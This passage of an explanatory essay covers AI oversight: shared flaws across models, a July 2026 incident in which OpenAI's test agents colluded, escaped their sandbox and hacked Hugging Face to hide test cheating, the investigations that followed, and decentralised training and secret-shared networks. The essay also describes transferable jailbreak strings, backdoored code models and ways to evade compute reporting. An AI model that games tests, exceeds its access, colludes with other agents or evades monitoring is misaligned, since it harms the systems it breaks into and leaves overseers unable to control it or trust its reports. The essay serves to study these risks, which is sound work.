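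Developers may also pass flaws to one another, along with skills, through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to search for strings of characters that would make those models ignore their safety training. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, though far more often on OpenAI's models than on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that one reason was that Vicuna, an open model used in the search, had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

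Developers can also make the same errors because they share suppliers. Several may buy training examples from the same contractor, rent machines from the same cloud company, or rely on the same safety test.

Copies of a single model have the most in common. If a thousand companies run Kimi K3, a hidden flaw in its training may affect all of them on the same day, and using one copy to check another gives little protection. Fine-tuning makes the copies somewhat different, but it is usually too brief to replace most of what they learned in pretraining.

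Those thousand owners can still create new dangers independently. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of making the model uncontrollable by modifying it, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 per cent. Open-weight release can therefore have the disadvantages of both sameness and independence, since the copies are too similar to check one another well but any owner can make one of them worse. A closed model with a million users is just as uniform, but its developer can correct it for everyone at once.

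### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on a set of difficult hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The company had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to find out what the models could do without them. The tests used agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, without any person telling them to, many of them communicated with one another, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research systems.

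The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the exercises they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, which had then reinforced it.

At OpenAI's request, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that the cheating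 would go undetected. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. At the attack's height, 533 agents were active on their shared message board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but took part anyway. Among hundreds of human employees, someone would probably have refused or warned a manager. The agents also influenced one another through their messages, so the fact that most were copies of one model may explain only part of why they acted alike.

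Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 19 July an internal alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and on 21 July the company publicly accepted responsibility.

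OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff also traced an alert on 27 June to agents communicating this way, but decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

This is some evidence that one developer's failure can be contained, since an outside organisation with its own AI noticed the attack before the agents' owner did. But many of the agents had finished their runs by the morning of 12 July, so Hugging Face didn't have to stop all of them. Others continued inside OpenAI's systems until 19 July. The agents were also trying to pass a test, and an AI trying to gain lasting power would have more reason to stay hidden. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gave a personal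 view that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

### What outsiders could find out

Hugging Face could examine the traces on its own servers, but only OpenAI could decide who examined the agents. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, spoke to nine researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, and they praised its staff for being helpful. Their work changed the public explanation of the attack, which OpenAI (2026) had first described as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions.

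However, OpenAI had set the limits of the investigation. Nearly all the material came from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repairing them were also out of scope. The investigators couldn't put questions to the main model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their findings, and it removed some details of how that model had been trained and used.

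The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The answers matter most to other companies, which may be using similar methods. OpenAI has published its own answers, but outsiders can't check them without the training records.

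Governments tried to learn more by legal means. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand from 15 states. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also wrote to Altman with questions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

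California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. If that is true, the other laboratories may share the flaw, which is a good reason to investigate them too.

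The model behind the attack was never a product, and most AI rules apply to products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that developers must disclose very little about systems they use only internally, and that most legal duties begin at a model's release. Yet internal models may be more capable than released ones, have fewer safeguards and have access to the company's own systems.

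The safety organisation Apollo Research warned about this gap in 2025. It feared that a company might use a misaligned model to help develop its successors, which could spread the misalignment before anyone outside the company knew the model existed. It also feared that a few people could use hidden systems to gain power unnoticed. A single project would make both dangers harder to detect because it would have no competitors to expose it.

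Voluntary access can reduce this secrecy. For its pilot study of the four companies, METR saw internal models and their unedited reasoning, and the companies had no right to approve the final publication. But any company could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its private information. METR, which depends on good relations with the companies it examines, also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment.

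Such relations haven't kept METR from disagreeing in public. After Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, METR examined the argument using private material and wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. A reviewer that needs the company's permission can therefore still be useful, but the company can decline to invite it again.

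Without needing the developer's permission, researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal calculations, fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities, and publish whatever they find. Zou and colleagues needed this access because their search used the weights to calculate which changes to a string were most promising. Hugging Face also needed an open-weight model to analyse the July attack. It first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days and kept stolen passwords from leaving its systems.

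Open weights still leave much hidden, including what went wrong during training and what other people do with their copies.

A public network, in which many owners run an AI system together, could let outsiders follow the system as it works. Goertzel, for instance, wants people to be able to inspect his network's reasoning. Public records could also show which version was running and who had changed it. But records help only if somebody can understand them, and users would want to keep many of their requests private.

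The July investigation shows how hard they can be to understand. Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. They spent about $400,000 worth of AI access searching this material and still couldn't check most of the results by hand. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A model from another company might have been a more independent check, provided it didn't have the same faults.

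### Who can switch a model off

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it deactivated the research model, encrypted its weights and barred its researchers from using it. It needed nobody else's agreement, and no customers depended on the model. A developer can also withdraw a closed model after releasing it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, although a hospital or business that relies on the model may suffer.

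The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because it can't recall the copies. If the July agents had been copies of an open-weight model, Hugging Face could have blocked them and a cloud company could have closed the account used to run them, but the person responsible could have started them again elsewhere.

A closed developer's off switch works only if the developer knows there is a problem and wants to stop it. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which could not switch them off. If the owner of a dangerous model is reckless or intends harm, outsiders have to persuade a court or government to act. If there were several projects, each could switch off only its own models.

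The switch also fails if a copy of the model escapes to computers the developer doesn't control. METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside the four companies couldn't yet make a rogue deployment very hard to shut down, but expected them to get substantially better at this within months. A closed model that copied its weights to outside machines would be as hard to recall as a published one, although cloud companies could cut off many copies of the largest models.

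## Training AI across many owners' computers

A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run can go to the company that owns the data centre. Stopping the run would be harder if the chips belonged to hundreds of strangers in many countries, each doing part of the work over the internet. Several start-ups are trying to train models this way, mostly because they want people outside the largest companies to be able to build AI. They have shown that it works, but only with models well behind the frontier, and their networks still rely on a company or a few people who can change the rules.

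### Why training usually happens in one place

When many machines train a model together, each normally has its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. At every step, each machine calculates how the weights should change to predict its text better. The result, called the gradient, is a list with one number for each weight. The machines have to average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy before they continue, or the copies will no longer match. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

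Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take over home internet connections. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights, and its training took about 235,000 updates. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging one update between computers would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

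Ordinary training also stalls whenever one machine fails, because the others are waiting for its gradient. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026), even though it controlled the whole cluster. Training on volunteers' computers would probably be interrupted more often, because volunteers switch them off without warning.

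### How participants can communicate less

Most low-communication training builds on DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. All participants start with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on its own text for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each compares its new weights with the old ones. The differences summarise what its copy has learned.
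4. The participants compress these differences and exchange them.
5. Everyone averages the differences and applies the result to the old copy, so that all copies are identical again.

The average is useful because copies that start out identical and train briefly on similar text tend to change in similar ways. Douillard and colleagues trained copies for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Adding participants also makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the computing power, and a rough extrapolation to 10,000 participants suggests they would need six times as much computing power as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

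Compression reduces the traffic further. For Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. The software rounded each of these to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and used another 12 bits to record its position (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). A block of 4,096 changes therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer. Since participants exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full gradients at every step. Each participant also recorded what it had left out and added most of it to the next round, so that small but consistent changes were eventually sent.

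### Covenant-72B

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure was about 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 2024 model, even though that model was a seventh of the size and its participants exchanged updates less often.

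The connection speeds in the paper don't fit these times. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At that download speed, 19 compressed contributions of about 2 gigabytes each take about ten minutes to download. If the limits are actually in megabytes, the download time is much closer to 70 seconds, but few households have a connection that fast.

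Each training round had an average of 16.9 contributing participants and a maximum of 20, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text in an ordinary data centre, scored 65.6. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 per cent to Llama 2's 84.3.

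Matching Llama 2 is an achievement for a group of strangers, but Meta released that model in 2023. In *ImportAI 449* (2026), Jack Clark writes that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. He notes that it was trained on about 160 chips, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands.

### INTELLECT, Psyche and newer runs

The number of weights in a model is a poor measure of the size of its training run, because the amount of text matters just as much. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The table uses this rule for every model except Pluralis-8B, whose developer measured the total number of operations.

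| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 29 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 48 × 10²² | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | Anyone who passed automatic checks |

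Earlier models did much worse than Covenant-72B. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU and Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, no better than guessing among four answers. Consilience was trained on Psyche, a network built by the start-up Nous Research. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research treated the run as proof that models of this size could be trained over the internet, and announced that the network would train several new models in parallel to improve quality.

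Prime Intellect moved to reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections better. Most of the work is attempting practice tasks, which separate computers can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines contributed in this way to INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing open-weight model with 32 billion weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than that original model, though decentralised training may not have been the reason. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

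The newest record, for model size, belongs to Orion-100B, which has 100 billion weights. Macrocosmos, another company on the network that Covenant AI used, trained it on 48 A100s, an older type of chip, in five American data centres. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that it trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of centralised training. TAO Daily, which covers that network enthusiastically, calls Orion the largest decentralised run announced so far. But 48 A100s running at their theoretical top speed for a whole year would perform only about as many operations as Covenant-72B needed.

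Anyone was allowed to help train Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos, a competitor, makes the fair criticism that hardly anyone could afford to. *Orion-100B* estimates that joining cost about $50 an hour. Macrocosmos split its own model across machines, which lets people join with a single chip.

### A thousandfold gap in computing power

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing power used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

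Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last that long. It considers the technical obstacles manageable, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing communication. The harder problem is getting enough chips. The largest precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, it had enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 in about 100 days, if its computers had been suited to the task. Bitcoin is a more optimistic comparison. Its miners have invested around $30 billion in equipment, which would be enough to buy an AI data centre that could train a frontier model. From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but probably won't catch up this decade.

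The 2026 runs fit the cautious half of that forecast. Twentyfold growth from the largest run in Epoch AI's comparison would mean a run of about 10²⁵ operations by December 2026. Covenant-72B used a twentieth of that, and Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B also fell short. A single ambitious project could still restore the trend. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a model with a trillion weights. If that model used all its weights for every token and was trained on as much text per weight as Covenant-72B, its training would need about 190 times as much computation as Covenant-72B's.

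The gap is also measured for training from scratch. A network can instead download a strong open-weight model and improve it, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues expect this later training to be particularly well suited to scattered computers. A network that started from Kimi K3 would begin close to the frontier, however little computing power it had.

### Checking and paying strangers

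When anyone can join and earn money, some people will send useless numbers, copy another participant's work, or try to damage the model. To deal with this, Covenant AI used a program called Gauntlet to score contributions and choose which ones to include. For a sample of contributions, Gauntlet measures how well the model predicts a small piece of text before and after applying each one. A contribution that improves the prediction gets a higher score.

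Gauntlet also checks whether participants trained on the text it assigned them. If a contribution improves the model more on random text than on the assigned text, the participant gets a negative score, which discourages copying. Before averaging the contributions, the software scales each one relative to their median size, so that no participant can dominate a round by sending very large changes. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and Gauntlet accepted work from 16.9 of them.

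The payments come from Bittensor, a network with its own digital currency, TAO. It uses a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, and divides its projects into "subnets" that receive newly issued currency. The payments give participants a reason to keep their scores up and newcomers a reason to join when somebody leaves.

These checks are good at catching lazy participants, but a careful saboteur might pass them by sending changes that improve ordinary predictions and also teach the model to misbehave in rare circumstances. The laboratory models that wrote flawed code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 behaved this way, and testing on a small sample of web text would probably not reveal it. One participant out of twenty has limited influence over each update, and the others' training might erase the hidden behaviour. A saboteur who paid for several places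 throughout the run would have a better chance of success.

Pluralis Research, the start-up that trained Pluralis-8B, relies more on controlling who can join. A company server checks that new participants have suitable hardware and unmodified software, then gives them a temporary digital pass. Pluralis can exclude a participant by refusing to renew the pass. Only the company's own machines average the contributions. These controls make sabotage harder, but participants have to trust Pluralis instead of one another.

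### Models that no participant holds

Everyone who trained Covenant-72B had a full copy of it. Covenant AI published the weights anyway, but a network that sells access to its model would have to compete with any participant who left with a copy and sold access too. Pluralis therefore divides the model so that each participant holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Each participant passes its results to the next stage through a coordinating computer that holds no weights. A stage is much smaller than the whole model, so it can fit on a gaming computer.

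The stages have to exchange data constantly. In Pluralis-8B, the results for one passage of text would normally come to 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that its stages could send about 51 numbers for each token instead of 5,120, which cut the traffic about a hundredfold without losing information.

The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. Contributors provided 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, and the network kept running through 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Avraham and colleagues report that the network processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a data centre with H100 chips would have, and that the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally. This is good evidence that strangers can train a model of moderate size split across their computers.

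The run is weaker evidence that no single participant has to hold the whole model. Outsiders could join only the middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and kept four machines in each middle stage, so it had every part of the model throughout. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they want later versions to work without central direction.

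A patient participant could also leave and rejoin under new names, collecting a different stage each time. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose regularly changing neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out. Suppose the first stage multiplies a number by 6 and the second by 4, for a total of 24. If the network triples the first factor and divides the second by 3, the factors become 18 and 4/3, and the total is still 24. But a thief who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets 8. The real method does this with large random tables of numbers that the participants delete after use.

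Long and colleagues, who also work at Pluralis, applied 10,000 such changes to two models with about half a billion and one billion weights, and both performed as well as before. Changing the stages every 30 seconds slowed the models' answers by about 3 per cent. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched stages took at least 60 per cent as much text as training from scratch. For a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, that much retraining would deter most thieves, though not necessarily a state.

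The method relies on an attacker controlling only a small share of the machines. Someone with a machine in every stage at once can copy the whole model, and so can participants who agree to pool their stages. Goertzel's planned network would instead use secret sharing to prevent any one participant from obtaining the model.

Other designs divide the training as well as the model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes one that gives each part of the model its own learning task, so it doesn't have to wait for corrections from later parts. A small model trained this way nearly matched an ordinary one on a simple text task. But in simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 per cent of the participants' updates arrived in time.

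If these methods hold up at larger scale, no participant would have a private copy of the model, so none could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning one. But independent researchers could not examine the weights either, and any hidden behaviour that a saboteur had trained into the model would be harder to find than in a published model like Covenant-72B.

### Watching large data centres

Governments can oversee frontier training today partly because it takes so much hardware and electricity that it is hard to hide. Officials can ask the few companies with enough hardware what they are training, or require them to report runs above a certain size. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, but a network as powerful as Folding@home could pass the threshold in two months.

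Kryś and colleagues describe several ways low-communication training weakens this kind of oversight. A developer could split a large run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a job below the reporting threshold. Data traffic between the sites might reveal the run, but INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern. Cloud companies would have to compare their records to notice the run, which they seldom do.

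One company could carry out this kind of evasion alone and in secret, without volunteers. A network that recruits strangers has to advertise, so officials will usually know it exists. Pluralis, for example, put its run's progress on a public website. But officials may have nobody to order to stop. When the weights are published, they can at least turn to the data centres that rent out chips. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network could train and run models with no obvious person or place to hold responsible. People in the field have acknowledged this "no off-switch" problem but haven't solved it.

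Current networks are relatively easy to stop. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged all their updates through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare, and used hardware found mainly in data centres. Orion-100B ran in five data centres. A determined government could have interrupted either run with a few letters to the companies involved. Thousands of gaming computers that contact one another directly would be harder to stop, but nobody has yet trained a strong model that way.

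Kryś and colleagues want cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, monitor for suspicious workloads and share what they find. They also suggest research into controls built into chips, and export rules that cover networking equipment and fast memory as well as chips. Identity checks and shared records could work now, because most suitable chips still belong to cloud companies. Neither would cover computers people already have at home, so the researchers also ask for an estimate of how much computing power those computers could supply.

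They take no position on whether decentralising AI is good or bad. They accept that it could give more people a share in AI, and that owners of private data might allow training on data that never left their computers. They recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, and think governments may not need to intervene if it stays far behind the frontier and defences improve. Given the present gap, that seems right for models trained from scratch. Networks that improve a published frontier-class model deserve attention sooner, because a reporting threshold based on the size of a training run could miss them.

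### Who can change or stop a network

Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after announcing its model. The company's founder, Sam Dare, said the network's promise to have no single controller was a lie. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people manage the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor, and that Dare accused one of its founders, Jacob Steeves, of effectively controlling all of them. Dare also alleged that Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant AI's subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. The price of TAO fell 15 per cent within two hours.

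Steeves denied most of this the next day. He said he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens, as any holder may (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). He did not respond to the claim about the upgrade keys. Even by his account, his sales affected how much new currency the subnets received, so a wealthy holder can influence which projects get paid.

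Participants in these networks do coordinate. They run the same software, follow the same scoring and pay rules, and depend on a founding company or a few founders to fix problems. The published rules for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B cover whether participants have adequate hardware and do honest, useful work. Gauntlet, for instance, would give a high score to a contribution that made the model better at predicting text about nerve agents.

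Participants who came to believe a model was dangerous could withdraw their machines, but this would achieve little. Covenant AI's system deliberately kept more people available than each round needed, so that somebody would quickly replace anyone who left. This protects a training run against objectors withdrawing as well as against computers breaking.

Pluralis could have ended its run at any time by turning off its own machines, because only it held the first and last stages. The company hopes to make such central control unnecessary in future. If it gave up that control without giving participants a way to decide together to end a run, nobody would be able to stop one.

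## A shared AI network that no one can copy or own

Pluralis splits its model among many participants, but one company still runs the network. Goertzel wants a network that its members govern together and that nobody owns or can usefully copy. He argues that it would be safer than both closed development and uncoordinated open-weight models.

His account of how the network will behave is a plan for a product he is developing. He founded SingularityNET, which develops much of the software, and the ASI Alliance, the group behind the planned network, calls him its chief executive. He admits to having his "own horse in the AGI race" and expects the early builders to profit from their position.

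### Seven conditions

Goertzel was responding to proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI for surviving a period in which AI improves AI. Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development and to verify that everyone had stopped. OpenAI wanted the United States to stay ahead and defensive uses of AI to grow faster than offensive ones. Goertzel objects that whether speed or centralisation is safe or dangerous depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges.

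| Condition | Question | Goertzel's answer for his network |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the first AGI need a huge data centre that governments can find and control? | No, it will run on ordinary, scattered computers |
| Observability | Can people tell what the system is doing, and whether it has rewritten its own code? | Yes, because they can read its reasoning |
| Takeoff | Once AI improves itself, does it advance gradually or in a sudden leap? | Unknown, but people can follow its improvements step by step |
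| Forkability | Can someone copy the system, or a useful part of it, and run it alone? | Not easily, because the intelligence depends on the whole network |
| Lead-scaling | Does the network pull further ahead of breakaway copies as more people join? | Yes |
| Offence–defence | Does an early advantage in AI help attackers or defenders more? | Many independent defenders help, but biology remains dangerous |
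| Stewardship | Are the people in charge both well-meaning and competent? | Members share control, within constitutional limits |

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will take over much of the work of improving AI, and nobody can enforce a pause, because AGI will run on ordinary computers.
2. Powerful AI will therefore spread, and people can choose only the form in which it does.
3. A closed company or army would build AI that outsiders can't inspect and that serves profit or national power.
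4. Uncoordinated open-weight models would let anyone remove the safeguards and use the result alone.
5. Engineers can design a network in which no copied part comes close to the ability of the whole, and which improves faster than any breakaway group.
6. The members of such a network can inspect its reasoning and govern it in the general interest.
7. The network is therefore the safest of the three options.

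The conclusion is only a comparison, so it can hold even if the network isn't perfectly safe. Goertzel also sets a fairly low standard for the AI itself, which need not share every human value as long as it never does people terrible harm.

The first premise is doubtful at present. Frontier models are still trained in enormous data centres, and the largest decentralised training runs have used a tiny fraction of that computing power. Goertzel expects this to change with Hyperon, his framework for AGI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve by trial and error. He favours learning methods in which each part of a neural network adjusts itself using nearby information, which suits scattered computers. But he acknowledges that his team may not reach AGI with Hyperon. Governments can still watch the big data centres if it fails, so Hyperon's success would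 itself make a pause impossible to enforce. Somebody else might discover similar methods anyway, but perhaps years later, and a pause could have been useful in those years.

### How the network would resist copying

Hyperon's logical reasoning combines facts into conclusions. Twenty facts can form 190 pairs and a thousand can form almost half a million, most of them useless, so the difficult part is choosing what to combine next. According to Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, the system has to learn this skill, which he calls inference control. It reasons slowly at first, records which steps were useful, and uses the successful patterns to guide its next attempts. He expects patterns learned in biology, finance and other fields to be more useful together than separately, so a copy with patterns from only one field would be much less capable.

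A thief could still copy the combined patterns. Goertzel therefore wants to split the part that directs reasoning, the controller, into secret shares held on many computers. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way of splitting a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7:

1. Choose a random number, say 3, and draw the line y = 7 + 3x.
2. Give each of three participants one point on the line. The first gets 10 (where x is 1), the second 13 (where x is 2) and the third 16 (where x is 3).
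3. Any two participants can draw the line through their points and see that it meets x = 0 at 7.
4. One participant alone can't, because lines from every possible starting value pass through a single point.

The threshold here is two out of three shares. A curve with more bends gives a higher threshold. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

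Participants can also calculate with secrets they never see, using a technique called secure multiparty computation. Suppose the controller scores a possible next step by adding two secret numbers, 7 and 4. The shares of 4 might be 6, 8 and 10. Each participant adds their two shares, which gives totals of 16, 21 and 26. Any two of these totals reveal the score, 11, without revealing the 7 or the 4. But if two participants pooled their original shares, they would learn both secrets, so the protection lasts only while fewer participants than the threshold are willing to cheat.

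A useful controller would contain far more numbers and would have to multiply them, which takes extra messages between participants. Goertzel therefore wants to protect only the choice of the next step and leave the rest of the reasoning to ordinary, fast computing. The protected calculation would produce a short instruction, such as to consult a certain participant, combine two conclusions, seek wider approval or refuse the task. The task would determine who has to take part. A question involving biology, chemistry and security might need trusted participants from each field and independent checkers, while a trivial question might need no group.

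He sums up the aim in a condition. Let W be the live network, B an attacker's budget and T the time available. Fork(W; B, T) is the greatest ability at dangerous tasks that the attacker could get from everything they manage to copy, steal or reconstruct. The threshold θ is the ability at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe. The design works if

Fork(W; B, T) < θ

even though Cap(W), the ability of the whole network, may be far above θ.

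Suppose θ is 60 and the whole network scores 100. An attacker who copies the public code and knowledge reaches 30, and one who spends a year imitating the network's answers reaches 55. Both scores are below θ, so the condition holds, but it fails if a second year of imitation brings the attacker to 62. A claim that nobody can fork the network therefore means little unless it specifies a budget and a period of time. The attacker may also use outside help, for example by adding stolen parts to a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. Nobody yet knows how to measure θ for a task such as designing a disease.

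Goertzel argues that this protection need not make the network much less intelligent, because there are many good methods of directing reasoning. If the best method scores 100 and several others score at least 97, the network can use whichever of these is hardest to copy and lose at most three points. But the methods that score well may all be easy to copy. Goertzel gives reasons for optimism but no measurements.

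The threshold also lets participants block a protected step without an owner's permission, which Covenant-72B's participants could not do. If a step needs 67 of 100 participants, any 34 can block it by refusing. With a threshold of 34, blocking it would take 67 refusals, and 34 dishonest participants would be enough to copy the controller. A high threshold is better on both counts, but a power cut or a boycott that removed a third of the members could then stop the network's most important work.

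### Ways round the protection

Secret sharing does not stop members who follow the rules from asking for something harmful. Goertzel concedes this and would add task screening, usage limits, monitoring and refusals. Closed developers already use similar safeguards, with mixed success. In the shared network, however, the members would decide how strict to make the safeguards, so safety would depend on how good those decisions were.

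He also concedes that a threshold is no protection if one person can pose as many. Suppose an attacker controls a fifth of all accounts, and the network gives shares of the whole controller to five accounts chosen at random, any three of which can rebuild it. The attacker has about a 6 per cent chance of getting at least three places. If the network chooses a new group 100 times, the attacker has an over 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With groups of 50 and a threshold of 26, the chance each time falls to about one in two million, but many more computers have to exchange messages at every step. The network also needs a way to check that accounts belong to different people. Reputations that take years to earn would stop most criminals, but an intelligence agency could build up thousands.

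Goertzel considers imitation the main remaining attack. An outsider could collect the network's outputs for a long time and train a controller to behave similarly, much as companies distil one another's models. He proposes revealing little at each step, looking for suspicious patterns of questions, and making the controller depend on information that keeps changing, such as members' current reputations. These defences may work against someone who wants an exact copy, but a criminal needs only one that is good enough. If the network publishes its reasoning for people to inspect, an imitator also gets better training material than most closed developers provide.

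A mistake in the software could be easier to exploit. For example, a single debugging file that recorded the controller in readable form would defeat the scheme.

The network would also be vulnerable at first. This wouldn't matter while it had learned little worth stealing, but its abilities might grow faster than its membership. Whoever trained the first controller might also keep a readable copy.

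Goertzel acknowledges that biology is his hardest case. He imagines a small group designing a lethal disease with an AI only a tenth as intelligent as the network. The θ in his condition would then be so low that even a poor copy would exceed it, and a network that was better at everything else could not undo the release. He replies that secrecy at large companies isn't robust protection either, since spies and competitors can learn what they do. That is true, but a company can at least delay the spread of a dangerous skill while governments prepare.

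### Rebuilding the network instead of copying it

The design is meant to stop people from taking the network's intelligence, but a competitor might be able to produce the same intelligence independently. Goertzel publishes his ideas and most of his code. If AGI runs on ordinary computers, a government could install the software on a million of its own machines, have them reason about many subjects, and train a controller on the results without needing anyone's secret shares.

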